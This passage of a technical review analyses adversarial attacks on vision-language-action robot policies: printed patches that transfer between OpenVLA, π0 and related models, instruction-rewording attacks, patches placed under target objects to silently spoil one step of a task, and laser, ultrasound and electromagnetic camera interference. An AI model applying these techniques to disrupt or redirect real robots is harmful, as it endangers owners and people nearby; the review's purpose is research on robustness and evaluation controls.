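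Newer policies are sturdier but still far from reliable. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before an attempt and 20 made during it. Under the changes made beforehand, OpenVLA's excess failure was 48%, and that of MolmoAct2, a 2026 policy, was 27%. The same study shows why a drop in percentage points can mislead. π0 had the smallest drop, about 25 points, because its success rate started at only 63.8%. MolmoAct2 fell 26 points from 97.2%. Measured by excess failure, π0 did much worse, losing 39% of its successes compared with MolmoAct2's 27%.

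A good overall score can also hide a specific weakness. A newer policy described in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus tests, but only 60.9% of those with camera changes and 58.4% of those with layout changes.

The study by Chen and colleagues matters most for patches because it includes occlusion, which means blocking part of the camera's view. They tested each of seven policies on 200 clean attempts and 13,200 disturbed ones, and paired every disturbed attempt with a clean one. Occlusion did the most damage of the 22 disturbances, with excess failure averaging 67% and ranging from 56% to 77% across the policies. They set their masks to cover 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, whereas the patches of Fu and colleagues cover 5%, so a small patch probably does less harm by blocking the view. But an adversarial patch always hides something, so part of its effect may not come from its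 printed pattern.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

Some attacks change the robot's instruction instead of its surroundings. To test such an attack, researchers need a policy whose movements depend on what the instruction means, and a high LIBERO score does not guarantee this. The small network trained by Jiang and colleagues received no language, only a learned label for each task, yet it completed at least 98.8% of attempts on three of the four suites.

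Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction in *When Vision Overrides Language*. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7% and π0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. On most suites, the scene alone often reveals which task the policy was trained to do there. On LIBERO-Goal, where every task uses the same scene, all three success rates fell to about 10% or below.

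The researchers then gave the policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the old one in 78.6%. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% and the old one in 60.9%.

OpenVLA-OFT would almost always ignore a new instruction in such a scene, whether it came from the owner or an attacker, so a failed attack could be mistaken for strong resistance. A closed robot that follows spoken requests more faithfully could be much easier to redirect. For π0.5, if an attacker's instruction worked in 10% of attempts, that rate would be only slightly below the 13.2% for legitimate new instructions, so it would not by itself show that the attack was weak.

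Some policies that seem to ignore language do respond to it, but mostly by recalling where the named object stood in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six policies for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the scene's original target. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the newly named object's training location, even though the object was no longer there. An attacker who changes a noun might therefore redirect π0 in a familiar scene but achieve nothing useful after someone rearranges the table.

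Text can also disrupt a policy that does not follow its meaning. Chen and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to the instruction without changing the original request. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its clean success rate, while five of the seven policies kept about 60% or more under the mildest version. A failed task therefore does not show that the robot obeyed the attacker. Researchers studying instruction attacks should first check how often the policy obeys legitimate changes of instruction, then record which task the arm carries out under attack.

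### The controls a patch study needs

Each control below rules out one ordinary explanation for a failure. Like the control cards described earlier, the three control patches should match the attack patch in size and position.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Clean runs, alternating with attacked runs | The policy fails anyway, or the camera or lighting has changed during the experiment |
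| Occlusion by a patch of one plain colour | The patch hides something the policy needs |
| Random noise | Any busy, unfamiliar pattern disturbs the policy |
| An unoptimised picture, such as a photograph of a robot arm | The subject of the picture causes the failure, without any computation on a model |
| The same tasks and starting positions for every model | One model had easier tasks than another |

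Fu and colleagues include clean runs, noise and an unoptimised picture of an arm in their comparison, but no plain-coloured patch. Of these controls, the picture causes the most failures for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, at 66.2% of attempts. If a new patch made OpenVLA fail 70% of attempts, the excess failure would be 64% measured against clean runs, but (70 − 66.2) / (100 − 66.2), or 11%, measured against the picture. Optimising the patch would therefore have added little to the effect of a photograph.

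If one policy runs on Spatial and another on Long, a difference in excess failure may come from the tasks, so every model needs to run the same ones. Ordinary failures still have to be measured when researchers attack only the starting positions from which a policy has already succeeded once. Some of those successes were lucky, and the policy would fail from a few of the same positions on a second clean run. The researchers would need to make that second run and use its failure rate as C in the formula.

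## How well one attack carries over between open policies

In published tests, attacks developed on one open policy and applied directly to another have had effects ranging from almost total failure of the target policy to no measurable change. They usually do the most harm to policies closely related to the surrogate, but a patch has also disabled policies with very different designs, so shared ancestry explains only part of the variation.

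### First tests on LLaRA

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed three kinds of patch on OpenVLA. The first pushes the predicted movement as far as possible from the correct one, the second changes the gripper's direction of travel, and the third steers the robot towards a movement the attacker has chosen. In simulation, the patches reduced the success rate by up to 100%, but the policy attacked was also OpenVLA.

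To test direct transfer, Wang and colleagues then tried eight of these patches on LLaRA, another VLA, in the simulated environment VIMA. They pasted each patch into the top-left corner of the image and ran tasks at four levels of difficulty. The last column gives the excess failure.

| Difficulty | Clean failure | Failure with the eight patches | Excess failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10.0% | 12.7% to 16.3% | 3% to 7% |
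| Level 2 | 11.9% | 16.5% to 27.2% | 5% to 17% |
| Level 3 | 20.8% | 26.2% to 29.2% | 7% to 11% |
| Level 4 | 66.2% | 67.5% to 76.4% | 4% to 30% |

Every patch raised the failure rate at every level, but all eight comparisons at a level use the same clean result, so one lucky clean run would make all the patches seem harmful. The experiment also had no random pattern as a control, so some or all of the effect could come from having any unfamiliar square in the picture.

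Two details of the set-up may have protected LLaRA. The patch was in the corner of the image, which is a poor place for it if the objects are elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also label the LLaRA version they used "Oracle", which usually means that the simulator supplies exact information, such as object positions. If LLaRA received those positions as text, a patch could not corrupt them. The test therefore shows at most that transfer was weak, not whether this was because the models differ or because the set-up was unfavourable.

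### Attacking features instead of movements

A common explanation for weak transfer is that Wang and colleagues computed their patches from OpenVLA's movement outputs. A gradient from such an output passes back through the output layer, the language model and the vision encoder, so the patch can depend on peculiarities of all three. If green stripes happen to raise OpenVLA's score for a leftward movement, the patch will contain green stripes, even if they have no such effect on any other policy.

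Image features are more likely than movement outputs to be similar across policies. Many encoders come from the same few public models, and any encoder that is useful for grasping has to distinguish the pot from the table. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an attack, UPA-RFAS, that doesn't use the surrogate's movement outputs. It searches for a patch that changes an image's features as much as possible, and it favours changes that are consistent across many images. It also draws the language model's attention to the patch and makes the patch's features resemble words such as "put" and "left". While computing the patch, the method makes tiny changes to the training images that counteract it, which favours patches whose effect is harder to disrupt.

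If an adversarial patch scrambles the features that show where a pot is, the attacked policy should have trouble whether it outputs movement tokens or continuous numbers.

### When the bound guarantees an effect

Lu and colleagues support this idea with a short proof. Let z be the surrogate's features for an image and g the victim's. They assume that a matrix A converts one into the other, apart from a remainder e:

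g = zA + e

Adding the patch changes these quantities by Δz, Δg and Δe, so Δg = ΔzA + Δe. When A converts a change, the result is at least σ_min times as large as the original, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of A. The proof also assumes that the size of Δe never exceeds some limit ε. In the worst case the remainder works directly against the converted change, which gives

size of Δg ≥ σ_min × size of Δz − ε

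Suppose a patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 units and ε is 2. If σ_min is 0.5, the victim's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units. If σ_min is 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, which is uninformative because the size of a shift can't be negative. The patch would then have to shift the surrogate's features by more than 20 units before the bound guaranteed any shift in the victim's.

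The patch may still work without a guarantee. Suppose the features are just one number for colour and one for position, and A preserves 90% of a change in colour but only 10% of a change in position. Then σ_min is 0.1 and the bound guarantees nothing, but a patch that shifts the colour number by 10 would still shift the victim's by 9, give or take 2.

The bound is probably uninformative in most cases, because real features have thousands of dimensions and σ_min describes the direction of change that carries over worst. The near-perfect correlations that Lu and colleagues report between surrogate and victim are for the directions that match best. The bound also cannot apply when OpenVLA is the surrogate and π0 is the victim, because the proof assumes equal feature lengths. OpenVLA's language model receives 4,096 numbers for each image tile, and π0's receives 2,048. Any matrix that converts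 4,096 numbers into 2,048 erases some directions completely, which makes the guaranteed shift zero.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a linear conversion between the two sets of features and obtained an R² of about 0.654, which means the conversion explains about 65% of the variance in the victim's features and leaves 35% unexplained. In size rather than variance, the typical unexplained part is √0.346, or about 59%, of the typical variation in the features. R² gives the most weight to the features that vary most, which may not be the ones that guide the gripper. It is also an average, whereas the proof requires a limit on ε that holds for every image. Two encoders could agree closely on ordinary images and still respond quite differently to a strange pattern.

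A large shift in the victim's features may not make the robot fail. The shift may concern a far corner of the table, or the robot may correct a small error in the next cycle, when a new picture shows the gripper slightly off course. But small errors can also build up. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared OpenVLA's movements with and without a patch on LIBERO-Spatial, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The scores were close, at 0.48 for their patch and 0.52 for random noise, but OpenVLA completed only 39.0% of its attempts with the patch, compared with 66.2% with noise. Measuring shifts in features or single movements is therefore a poor substitute for running the whole task.

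### OpenVLA's descendants and π0

Lu and colleagues ran whole tasks. They computed one patch on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long, and another on the original OpenVLA with real-world pictures from BridgeData V2, a large set of robot demonstrations. They call the second setting "physical", but they ran the main tests of both patches in the LIBERO simulator. Each patch covered 5% of the image, and they placed it where it would not hide the objects.

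| Victim | Clean success | Success, patch from simulated images | Success, patch from real images | Excess failure, simulated | Excess failure, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% | 94% | 59% |
| Four OpenVLA-OFT models, one per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 55% | 37% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 7% | 9% |

OpenVLA-OFT has a different action head from OpenVLA, so the first two rows show that a patch can still work when the action head changes. All the models in those rows descend from OpenVLA, but the damage differs between the rows, so ancestry is not enough to predict it. Among the four single-suite models, the one for LIBERO-Long succeeded in only 3% of attempts with the patch made from simulated images, while the other three averaged 57%. The surrogate had also learned LIBERO-Long, so it and the LIBERO-Long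 model shared a task suite as well as an encoder.

Patches that target movement outputs also transferred to OpenVLA-OFT. The best of those by Wang and colleagues reduced the all-suite model's success to 41.25% and the single-suite models' average to 60.75%. Attacking features worked considerably better in this experiment.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and tested the resulting patches on the single-suite models, using real training images. Without the feature terms, task success rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the part that attracts attention, the part that imitates words or the part that counteracts the patch during training changed task success by at most 2 points. These changes are within the margin of error, which is about 7 points with 400 attempts per result, so disturbing features may account for nearly all of the method's advantage.

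The drop from 92% to 86% on π0 is also uncertain. It comes from 400 attempts per condition, 100 on each suite. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 400) = 0.022

The 95% range for the drop in π0's success rate is 6 ± 4.3 points, or about 2 to 10, so the patch probably did some harm compared with clean runs. The true uncertainty is larger because the test used only one patch and ten tasks per suite. The best patch aimed at movements left π0 with 88.5% success, and the 2.5-point gap between the two attacks is well within the margin of error. The π0 results also don't include a test with a random pattern, so the 6-point drop could be due only to an unfamiliar object on the table.

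Lu and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot, which attempted three tasks three times each with the patch in view and failed every time. Nine failures in nine attempts are compatible with any true failure rate above about 66%. They do not name the policy or report a control patch, so the test provides little evidence of how different the two models were.

### VLA-Hijack's average, victim by victim

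In the work of Wang and colleagues, patches computed from movement errors came to resemble parts of a robot arm, although they were not designed to. Lu and colleagues regard the resemblance as overfitting to the surrogate's robot and expect it to limit transfer. Fu and colleagues instead regard it as a further sign that VLAs share a need to find their own arm in the picture before they can plan a movement.

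The VLA-Hijack attack has two parts. The first suppresses the features of the real arm by pushing the patched image's features away from those of the clean image, especially in the regions the encoder attends to most. The second makes the patch's features resemble those of a robot arm by alternately matching them to the text features of words such as "robot" and "claw" and to the average image features of the real arm.

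Fu and colleagues computed a patch on the OpenVLA version for LIBERO-Spatial and tested it on 11 other policy versions, with 500 attempts each. The average failure rate was 61.64%, but that average combines three very different results.

| Victims | Clean failure | Failure with the patch | Excess failure | Range across suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 28.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 99% to 100% |
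| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1% | 73.6% | 72% | 21% to 100% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3% | 21.1% | 14% | 5% to 23% |

The first row is close to a white-box result because all the OpenVLA versions started from the same weights and differ only in their final training. The other two rows are more relevant to closed robots.

UniVLA is also related to OpenVLA. *UniVLA* (2025) describes it as built on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model that OpenVLA is also built on. Fei and colleagues list its components as SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders and the Llama 2 language model, all of which OpenVLA uses too. But UniVLA predicts tokens for abstract actions, which a small separate decoder turns into movements. The patch's success on UniVLA is therefore good evidence that an attack can still work on a policy with a different action format when the encoder has the same origin.

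CronusVLA's resistance is harder to explain. According to *CronusVLA* (2025), its developers first train a policy to produce action tokens from a single picture, much as OpenVLA does. They then extend it to combine features from several past pictures, which a new decoder turns into movements. Fu and colleagues do not say which vision-language model underlies the versions they attacked. If it is Prismatic-7B, we would expect much more damage than they found, because of the shared ancestry. If it is another model, the resistance could come from a different encoder, the use of past pictures or the new decoder, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

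Ancestry also doesn't explain why the results vary so widely within UniVLA. All four versions have the same origin, but the patch ruined every attempt on LIBERO-Object and only 21% of otherwise successful attempts on LIBERO-Goal. On CronusVLA, sampling error could account for the difference between the patch and the unoptimised picture of an arm on Object and Long.

Transfer also works in the opposite direction. When Fu and colleagues computed patches on the four UniVLA versions, the average excess failure was about 83% on OpenVLA and 10% on CronusVLA. However, *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found in tests on vision-language models that good transfer from one model to another did not imply comparable transfer back. How well an attack transfers from OpenVLA to another policy is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well one transfers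 back.

An attacker does not need pictures from the victim's surroundings, at least when the victim is closely related to the model used to compute the patch. Fu and colleagues computed another patch from BridgeData V2, whose images show real scenes and a different model of arm. The patch again caused excess failure of 72% on UniVLA and about 10% on CronusVLA. The average failure rate was 63.68%, slightly higher than in the first test, but this average includes OpenVLA's Spatial version as a victim. Without that version, it would be 60.4%.

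Fu and colleagues' explanation of why the attack works is less certain. When they removed the suppression part, failure rates on UniVLA fell almost to the level of weaker attacks, which shows that imitating an arm is not enough. But suppression itself disturbs image features, much as UPA-RFAS does, and the encoder attends to the target object as well as the arm. The patch may succeed mainly because it damages the features the policy needs most, whatever they depict. Fu and colleagues did not compare VLA-Hijack with UPA-RFAS, which would have been the natural test of whether targeting the arm adds anything.

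### Patches from an ancestor

Pang and colleagues tested more directly whether a shared base model helps attacks carry over. They computed patches on vision-language models that had never controlled a robot, then placed them at random positions in the input images of policies built from those models. A randomly placed patch sometimes covers the target, so control patches are especially important. Plain grey patches and random-noise patches each made OpenVLA fail in about 30% of the cases where it succeeded without a patch.

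With OpenVLA as the victim, the results followed the degree of kinship.

| Model used to build the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success | Excess failure compared with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | – | 49.0% | – |
| Prismatic-7B | Both encoders and the language model | 33.2% | 32% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | The language model's origin | 43.8% | 11% |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP, one of the two encoders | 48.7% | 1% |

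The direct ancestor gave by far the best patch. Sharing only the language model helped a little, and sharing only SigLIP did not help measurably. In the $5,000 experiment described earlier, the laboratory chose OpenVLA as a surrogate for π0 partly because both include SigLIP, and this result weakens that reasoning. The patch test ran in the opposite direction and used PaliGemma before any robot training, but it suggests that a shared encoder alone is not a strong reason to expect an attack to transfer.

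UniVLA gave nearly the same result as OpenVLA. The best patch from Prismatic-7B lowered UniVLA's success rate from 93.1% to 46.0%, while noise lowered it to 67.6%. Success with the patch was again 32% lower than with noise.

The same approach barely worked on π0.5, which is built on PaliGemma. π0.5 completed 96.6% of its attempts without a patch, 94.6% with noise, and 93.6% with the combined version of the ancestor attack. The last two results are not distinguishable. Pang and colleagues argue that robot training changed much of PaliGemma, so the original model is a poor guide to what π0.5 now computes. They also argue that the repeated small updates of the flow-matching action head smooth out the disturbance.

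The first reason is plausible. The second is doubtful because every update uses the same patched image, and repetition can average out errors that vary between updates but not an error that pushes the same way each time. An older attack, a patch computed from OpenVLA's movement outputs with BridgeData images, reduced π0.5's success to 82.9%, a larger drop than the ancestor patches caused. This would not be expected from either kinship or the advantage of attacking features, since OpenVLA is not π0.5's ancestor, has a different kind of action head, and was attacked through its movement outputs.

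### A patch under the target object

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that flow matching offers no general protection, in *One Patch, Many Policies*. Their surrogate was FastWAM, a world action model, which is a type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. They computed a patch on it using LIBERO-Long, then tried the patch unchanged on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

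The patch was a 25-centimetre square on the table beneath the object the robot had to move. The object hid part of the patch, as it would in reality, and both of the robot's cameras saw the patch in correct perspective. For comparison, Liu, Lin and colleagues put a random pattern in the same place. They also rebuilt earlier attacks on FastWAM, including UPA-RFAS and *DRIFT* (2026), which was designed for flow-matching policies. The figures below are success rates over 400 attempts.

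| Victim | Clean | Random pattern | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 81.0% | 56.0% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 45.0% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 55.25% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 49.0% | 34.75% | 24.25% |

The new patch's excess failure over the random pattern is 68% on π0 and 44% on OpenVLA-OFT, differences far too large to be sampling error. π0 did worse than even FastWAM itself, which completed 35.25% of its attempts with the same patch. π0's near-immunity in the UPA-RFAS study was therefore specific to that study's surrogate and set-up.

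The comparison also complicates the argument for attacking shared image features. UPA-RFAS disturbs features near the start of the computation. The new patch disturbs the last internal features before FastWAM converts them into movements, and DRIFT interferes with the process that generates the movements. Both transferred better than UPA-RFAS to all four victims. Liu, Lin and colleagues had to adapt UPA-RFAS to a type of policy it was not designed for, which may have weakened it. But the results don't support a simple rule that patches transfer better the earlier their target comes in the computation.

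Much of the damage depends on where the patch is placed. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the same patch to three fixed spots on the table, π0's success rose from 24.25% to between 50% and 77%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 49.25% to between 75% and 86%. In the least effective spot, the computed patch did about as little harm to π0 as a random pattern beneath the target. Lu and colleagues placed their patches away from the objects, so their study measures a weaker threat than one that places them under the target.

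OpenVLA-OFT's second camera, mounted on the wrist, may matter as well. The policy also uses the robot's joint measurements, according to *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026). A patch that appears only in the main image leaves both inputs intact. OpenVLA has only one camera, so a patch computed on that policy may not work from the wrist camera's close and constantly changing viewpoint.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also showed that the position of the patch can determine which part of a task fails. Six of the LIBERO-Long tasks involve two movable objects. With the patch under the second object, the five policies completed only 10 of 300 attempts. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly. The pattern was weaker for π0, which handled the first object correctly in 38 of its 60 failures. An attacker who can choose where to put the patch could therefore spoil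 one step of a job while the rest appears normal, without computing a new patch for each object.

All of these victims were trained on LIBERO, which may not be true of a closed commercial robot. They learned from the same kind of demonstrations, with the same simulated arm, cameras and objects. This shared training may lead even policies with unrelated designs to rely on the same visual cues. Even a random pattern under the target reduced π0's success on LIBERO-Long from 85% to 44%, which suggests that the look of the table around an object is one of those cues. LLaRA, which worked in another environment, lost far less than most of the LIBERO policies, although the position of the patch and the missing controls make that comparison rough. To separate the effect of a shared model from that of shared training tasks, researchers would need to train the same victim on different robots and scenes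 and show each version the same patch.

### Attacks through wording

An attacker who controls the instruction does not need to print anything. The attack transfers directly if a sentence found using one policy also misleads another without further trials. Ordinary sentences seem better suited to this than strings of odd characters computed from gradients, because any policy that can follow English instructions can process them, whereas different language models split the odd strings into different tokens.

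Recent studies that attack several policies do not always test whether one attack carries over between them. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the attacker changes only the wording of the instruction before the robot starts, and the new instruction must still read as a version of the original command. An attempt succeeds if the objects end up where the attacker wanted. The method applies to policies that produce tokens and to those that produce continuous movements. But the attacker is allowed to try candidate instructions on the victim policy, in the same task environment, before choosing one, and so can find a different instruction for each policy. Success on several policies is therefore evidence that the method transfers, but it does not show whether an instruction found for one policy would work on another.

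*SABER* (2026) automatically makes small, plausible edits to a policy's instructions without using the policy's weights. It caused stronger effects than GPT-based attacks with 54.7% fewer character edits. This kind of black-box access is realistic for a robot that accepts instructions from the public. But this result also doesn't show whether a sentence prepared elsewhere would work on an owner's robot on the first attempt.

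The robustness tests by Chen and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues used text that nobody had optimised, but they give some reason to doubt that an attack on one open policy would carry over to another. Adding irrelevant clauses to the instruction made OpenVLA-OFT fail in almost all of its attempts, while most other policies failed far less often because of them. Yet when given no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did much better than π0. The same change in text can therefore have very different effects on two policies.

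A proper test would fix the sentences on the surrogate and give them unchanged to each victim, alongside harmless sentences of the same length.

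## Whether an attack works when rebuilt for another policy

A patch computed on one policy may have no effect on another only because it was built for the first. To check, researchers rebuild the attack using the second policy's weights, which tests method transfer. They have done this for policies that generate movements in quite different ways, and several fail almost completely against the rebuilt attack. A few other experiments used no weights, so they are better evidence of what an outsider could do.

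### Moving attacks from OpenVLA to other policies

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the three patch attacks of Wang, Han and colleagues for two more policies, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. SpatialVLA adds 3D position information and sorts movements into bins of varying size. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that replaces flow matching with tokens for compressed blocks of movements. The researchers had every model's weights. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

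| What the patch tries to do | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the movement away from the correct one | 100% | 39.5% | Not applicable |
| Change the gripper's direction | 94.2% | 43.6% | Not applicable |
| Steer towards a chosen movement | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |

The first two attacks need tokens that each stand for a small range of movement, and π0-FAST has no such tokens. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also criticises these attacks as tailored to OpenVLA and its use of seven numbers to describe each movement, and proposes an attack that needs only the vision encoder's weights.

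Li and colleagues do not correct for failures that happen without an attack. *Phantom Menace*, a study of interference with robot sensors by Lu, Chen and colleagues, found that its own copy of π0-FAST failed an average of 14.5% of the time when not attacked. If the two copies are comparable, the steering patch's excess failure rate on π0-FAST is only about 12%.

Such a weak result could mean that π0-FAST is robust or that the rebuilt attack suits it badly. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with an attack that needs very little rewriting. The attack slightly changes the whole camera image so that the robot stops moving. Only the target output differs between models. For OpenVLA it is a "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA it is an early end to the output. The attacker has the weights but does not know the user's instruction, so the method computes each image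 against 20 different instructions.

The altered images froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and a model the paper calls π0 in 59.8%. Random noise froze them in 8.3%, 0% and 0% of cases, respectively. These are percentages of images that froze the model, not of tasks that failed. The study doesn't report how often tasks fail with unaltered images, so random noise is the nearest baseline.

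The third result is probably weak evidence about flow matching. Wang, Li and colleagues say their π0 stops with an end-of-sequence token, which the original π0 does not produce. Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, list exactly the same four suite results under π0-FAST. FreezeVLA is therefore good evidence that a method transfers between policies that produce tokens, but the original π0 needs a separate test.

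### Why π0 looked resistant

π0's reputation comes partly from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*. They tried 17 disturbances on the LIBERO tasks, such as image noise, dead pixels, reworded instructions and outside forces on the arm. π0 did better than OpenVLA by 27.9 percentage points and better than π0-FAST by 5.1. Since π0 and π0-FAST share a vision-language model, Guo and colleagues credit the difference between them to π0's action head.

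By that reasoning, the action head explains only the 5.1 points. Much of the larger gap could have other causes. OpenVLA fails more often even without a disturbance, and it receives one camera image, while π0 receives two or three plus the arm's joint angles. Training on varied data may also have made both π0 and π0-FAST sturdier, as Fei and colleagues suggest.

None of the early attacks that seemed to confirm this reputation for robustness accounted for the ten updates through which π0 builds a movement. They targeted OpenVLA's movement outputs or image features. One of them, UPA-RFAS, barely affected π0.

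### Attacking π0 and π0.5 with their own weights

In *DRIFT*, Hoseong Tae and Jong-Seok Lee call the robustness of flow-matching policies "largely illusory". They argue that a patch meant to disturb all ten updates is hard to compute because the gradients from different updates conflict. For example, if brightening a pixel disturbs the first update and darkening it disturbs the last, the two gradients cancel and the pixel doesn't change. They measured this conflict by dividing the length of the combined gradient by the total length of the separate ones. The ratio is 1 for a single update and 0.45 for all ten.

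A patch aimed at all ten updates had an excess failure of only 14.9% on π0. A technique that reduces conflict between gradients raised this to 30.9%. For a patch aimed at the first five updates, the same technique raised excess failure from 77% to 100%. At least some of π0's apparent resistance therefore came from a weakness in the attacker's calculation.

DRIFT avoids the conflict by attacking only the first update. If the patch changes the direction v in that update by Δv, the block of movements is off by 0.1 × Δv, and every later update starts from the altered block. To test whether later updates would correct the error or enlarge it, Tae and Lee showed π0 the patch during one early update and a clean image during the rest. The error shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

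The main test took place in simulation. Tae and Lee used the weights to compute a patch from LIBERO-Spatial images. They then pasted it unchanged over the gripper in the wrist camera's view on all four suites. The patch for π0 covered about 2% of that view, and the one for π0.5 had to be twice as wide. Without a patch, π0 completed 95.0% of its attempts and π0.5 completed 97.3%. The table gives excess failure, averaged over three patches of each kind.

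| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Aimed at the final movements | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Aimed at image features | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In five traced attempts with the patch, π0's gripper closed within the first seven movements, compared with about the 46th on average without it. The arm then kept moving but never got near the bowl.

The older attack's 30.5% on π0.5 averages very uneven results. On LIBERO-Object, its three patches averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what we would expect if one patch made nearly every attempt fail and the other two hardly any. An attack on the final movements can apparently make π0.5 fail, but not reliably.

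In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that such an attack can be enough. They used π0.5's weights to compute a new, slight change to its whole camera image each time the policy planned its next movements. One version of the attack targeted only the final planned movements, and another also targeted every update the policy made while producing them. They worked mainly on one LIBERO-Spatial task that π0.5 almost always completed without an attack, and they excluded random seeds whose success rate without an attack was below 80%.

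When each pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, both versions lowered success by 98 percentage points, while random noise had no effect. With a limit of 2 levels, the simpler version lowered success by 87 points and the other by 91, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. The other version's advantage was clearer at 1 level, where it lowered success by 38 points, compared with 17 for the simpler one. On two other tasks, both versions had little effect at 1 level.

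Pan and colleagues conclude only that targeting the updates strengthens an attack on the π0.5 policy they tested. They leave open whether this holds for other flow-matching policies or for real robots. Their caution is justified because DRIFT did best on π0 by targeting one update, whereas Pan and colleagues gained from targeting every update on π0.5. The experiments differ in too many ways to contradict each other, but they do not support a general rule about where flow matching is weakest.

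"Largely illusory" is a fair description of the robustness of π0 and π0.5 against an attacker who has their weights. This does not contradict the result of Guo and colleagues, who mostly used unoptimised disturbances, because a policy can cope well with those and still fail against a pattern computed to break it. Tae and Lee's random patches also did little harm to π0.

### Attacks that need no weights

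An attacker without the weights can still search for a harmful pattern by trying many and watching what the robot does. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* with a ball about 6 centimetres across, printed with a computed texture. They tested it on π0 and RDT, each controlling a two-armed robot. RDT is a policy with 1.2 billion parameters that generates movements by diffusion.

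The averages below are worked out from the results for individual tasks: 13 in simulation and five on the real robot.

| Setting | π0 success, clean → with ball | Excess failure | RDT success, clean → with ball | Excess failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tidy table | 76.7% → 36.8% | 52% | 59.5% → 27.2% | 54% |
| Simulation, clutter and changing light | 35.7% → 1.8% | 95% | 33.2% → 2.0% | 94% |
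| Real robot | 60.2% → 28.4% | 53% | 43.2% → 17.6% | 59% |

Yang and colleagues report that the ball's effect on the real robot, measured in percentage points, was a little over 80% of its effect in simulation. But the real robot also failed more often without the ball, so the ball had fewer successes to turn into failures. On the same five tasks in tidy simulation, excess failure was 51% for π0 and 54% for RDT, so by this measure the ball's effect was no weaker on the real robot.

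The study didn't test a plain ball as a control, but it did test a texture computed only to make the arm's movements jerky. On the tidy table, that texture lowered π0's success rate by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 39.9 for the full attack. A plain ball would probably do no more harm than the weaker texture, so most of the full attack's effect seems to come from its pattern.

This is still far from an attack that a passer-by could carry out. Yang and colleagues computed one texture using both π0 and RDT, so neither was an unseen target. The search took 500 steps for each combination of policy and task, with two simulated runs per step. On a physical robot that needs two minutes per attempt, those 1,000 runs would take about 33 hours for one task. An outsider would need either a simulator containing the closed policy or the owner's permission to test balls on the robot for days.

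An attacker can interfere with sensors without such a search. Lu, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and disturbs the robot's cameras or microphone with light, ultrasound or electromagnetic signals. They simulated six kinds of camera interference on LIBERO, then tried them on a real arm that moved blocks. In simulation, the average clean success rate was 76.5% for OpenVLA and 94.2% for π0. On the real arm, π0 succeeded in all ten clean attempts. The table gives excess failure at the strongest setting in simulation and over ten attempts per row on the real arm.

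| Camera interference | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, simulation | π0, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser glare | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Projected picture | 49% | 3% | 90% |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 39% | 1% | 40% |
| Electromagnetic image cut | 97% | 19% | 100% |
| Laser stripes | 92% | 19% | 70% |
| Ultrasound blur | 100% | 35% | 90% |

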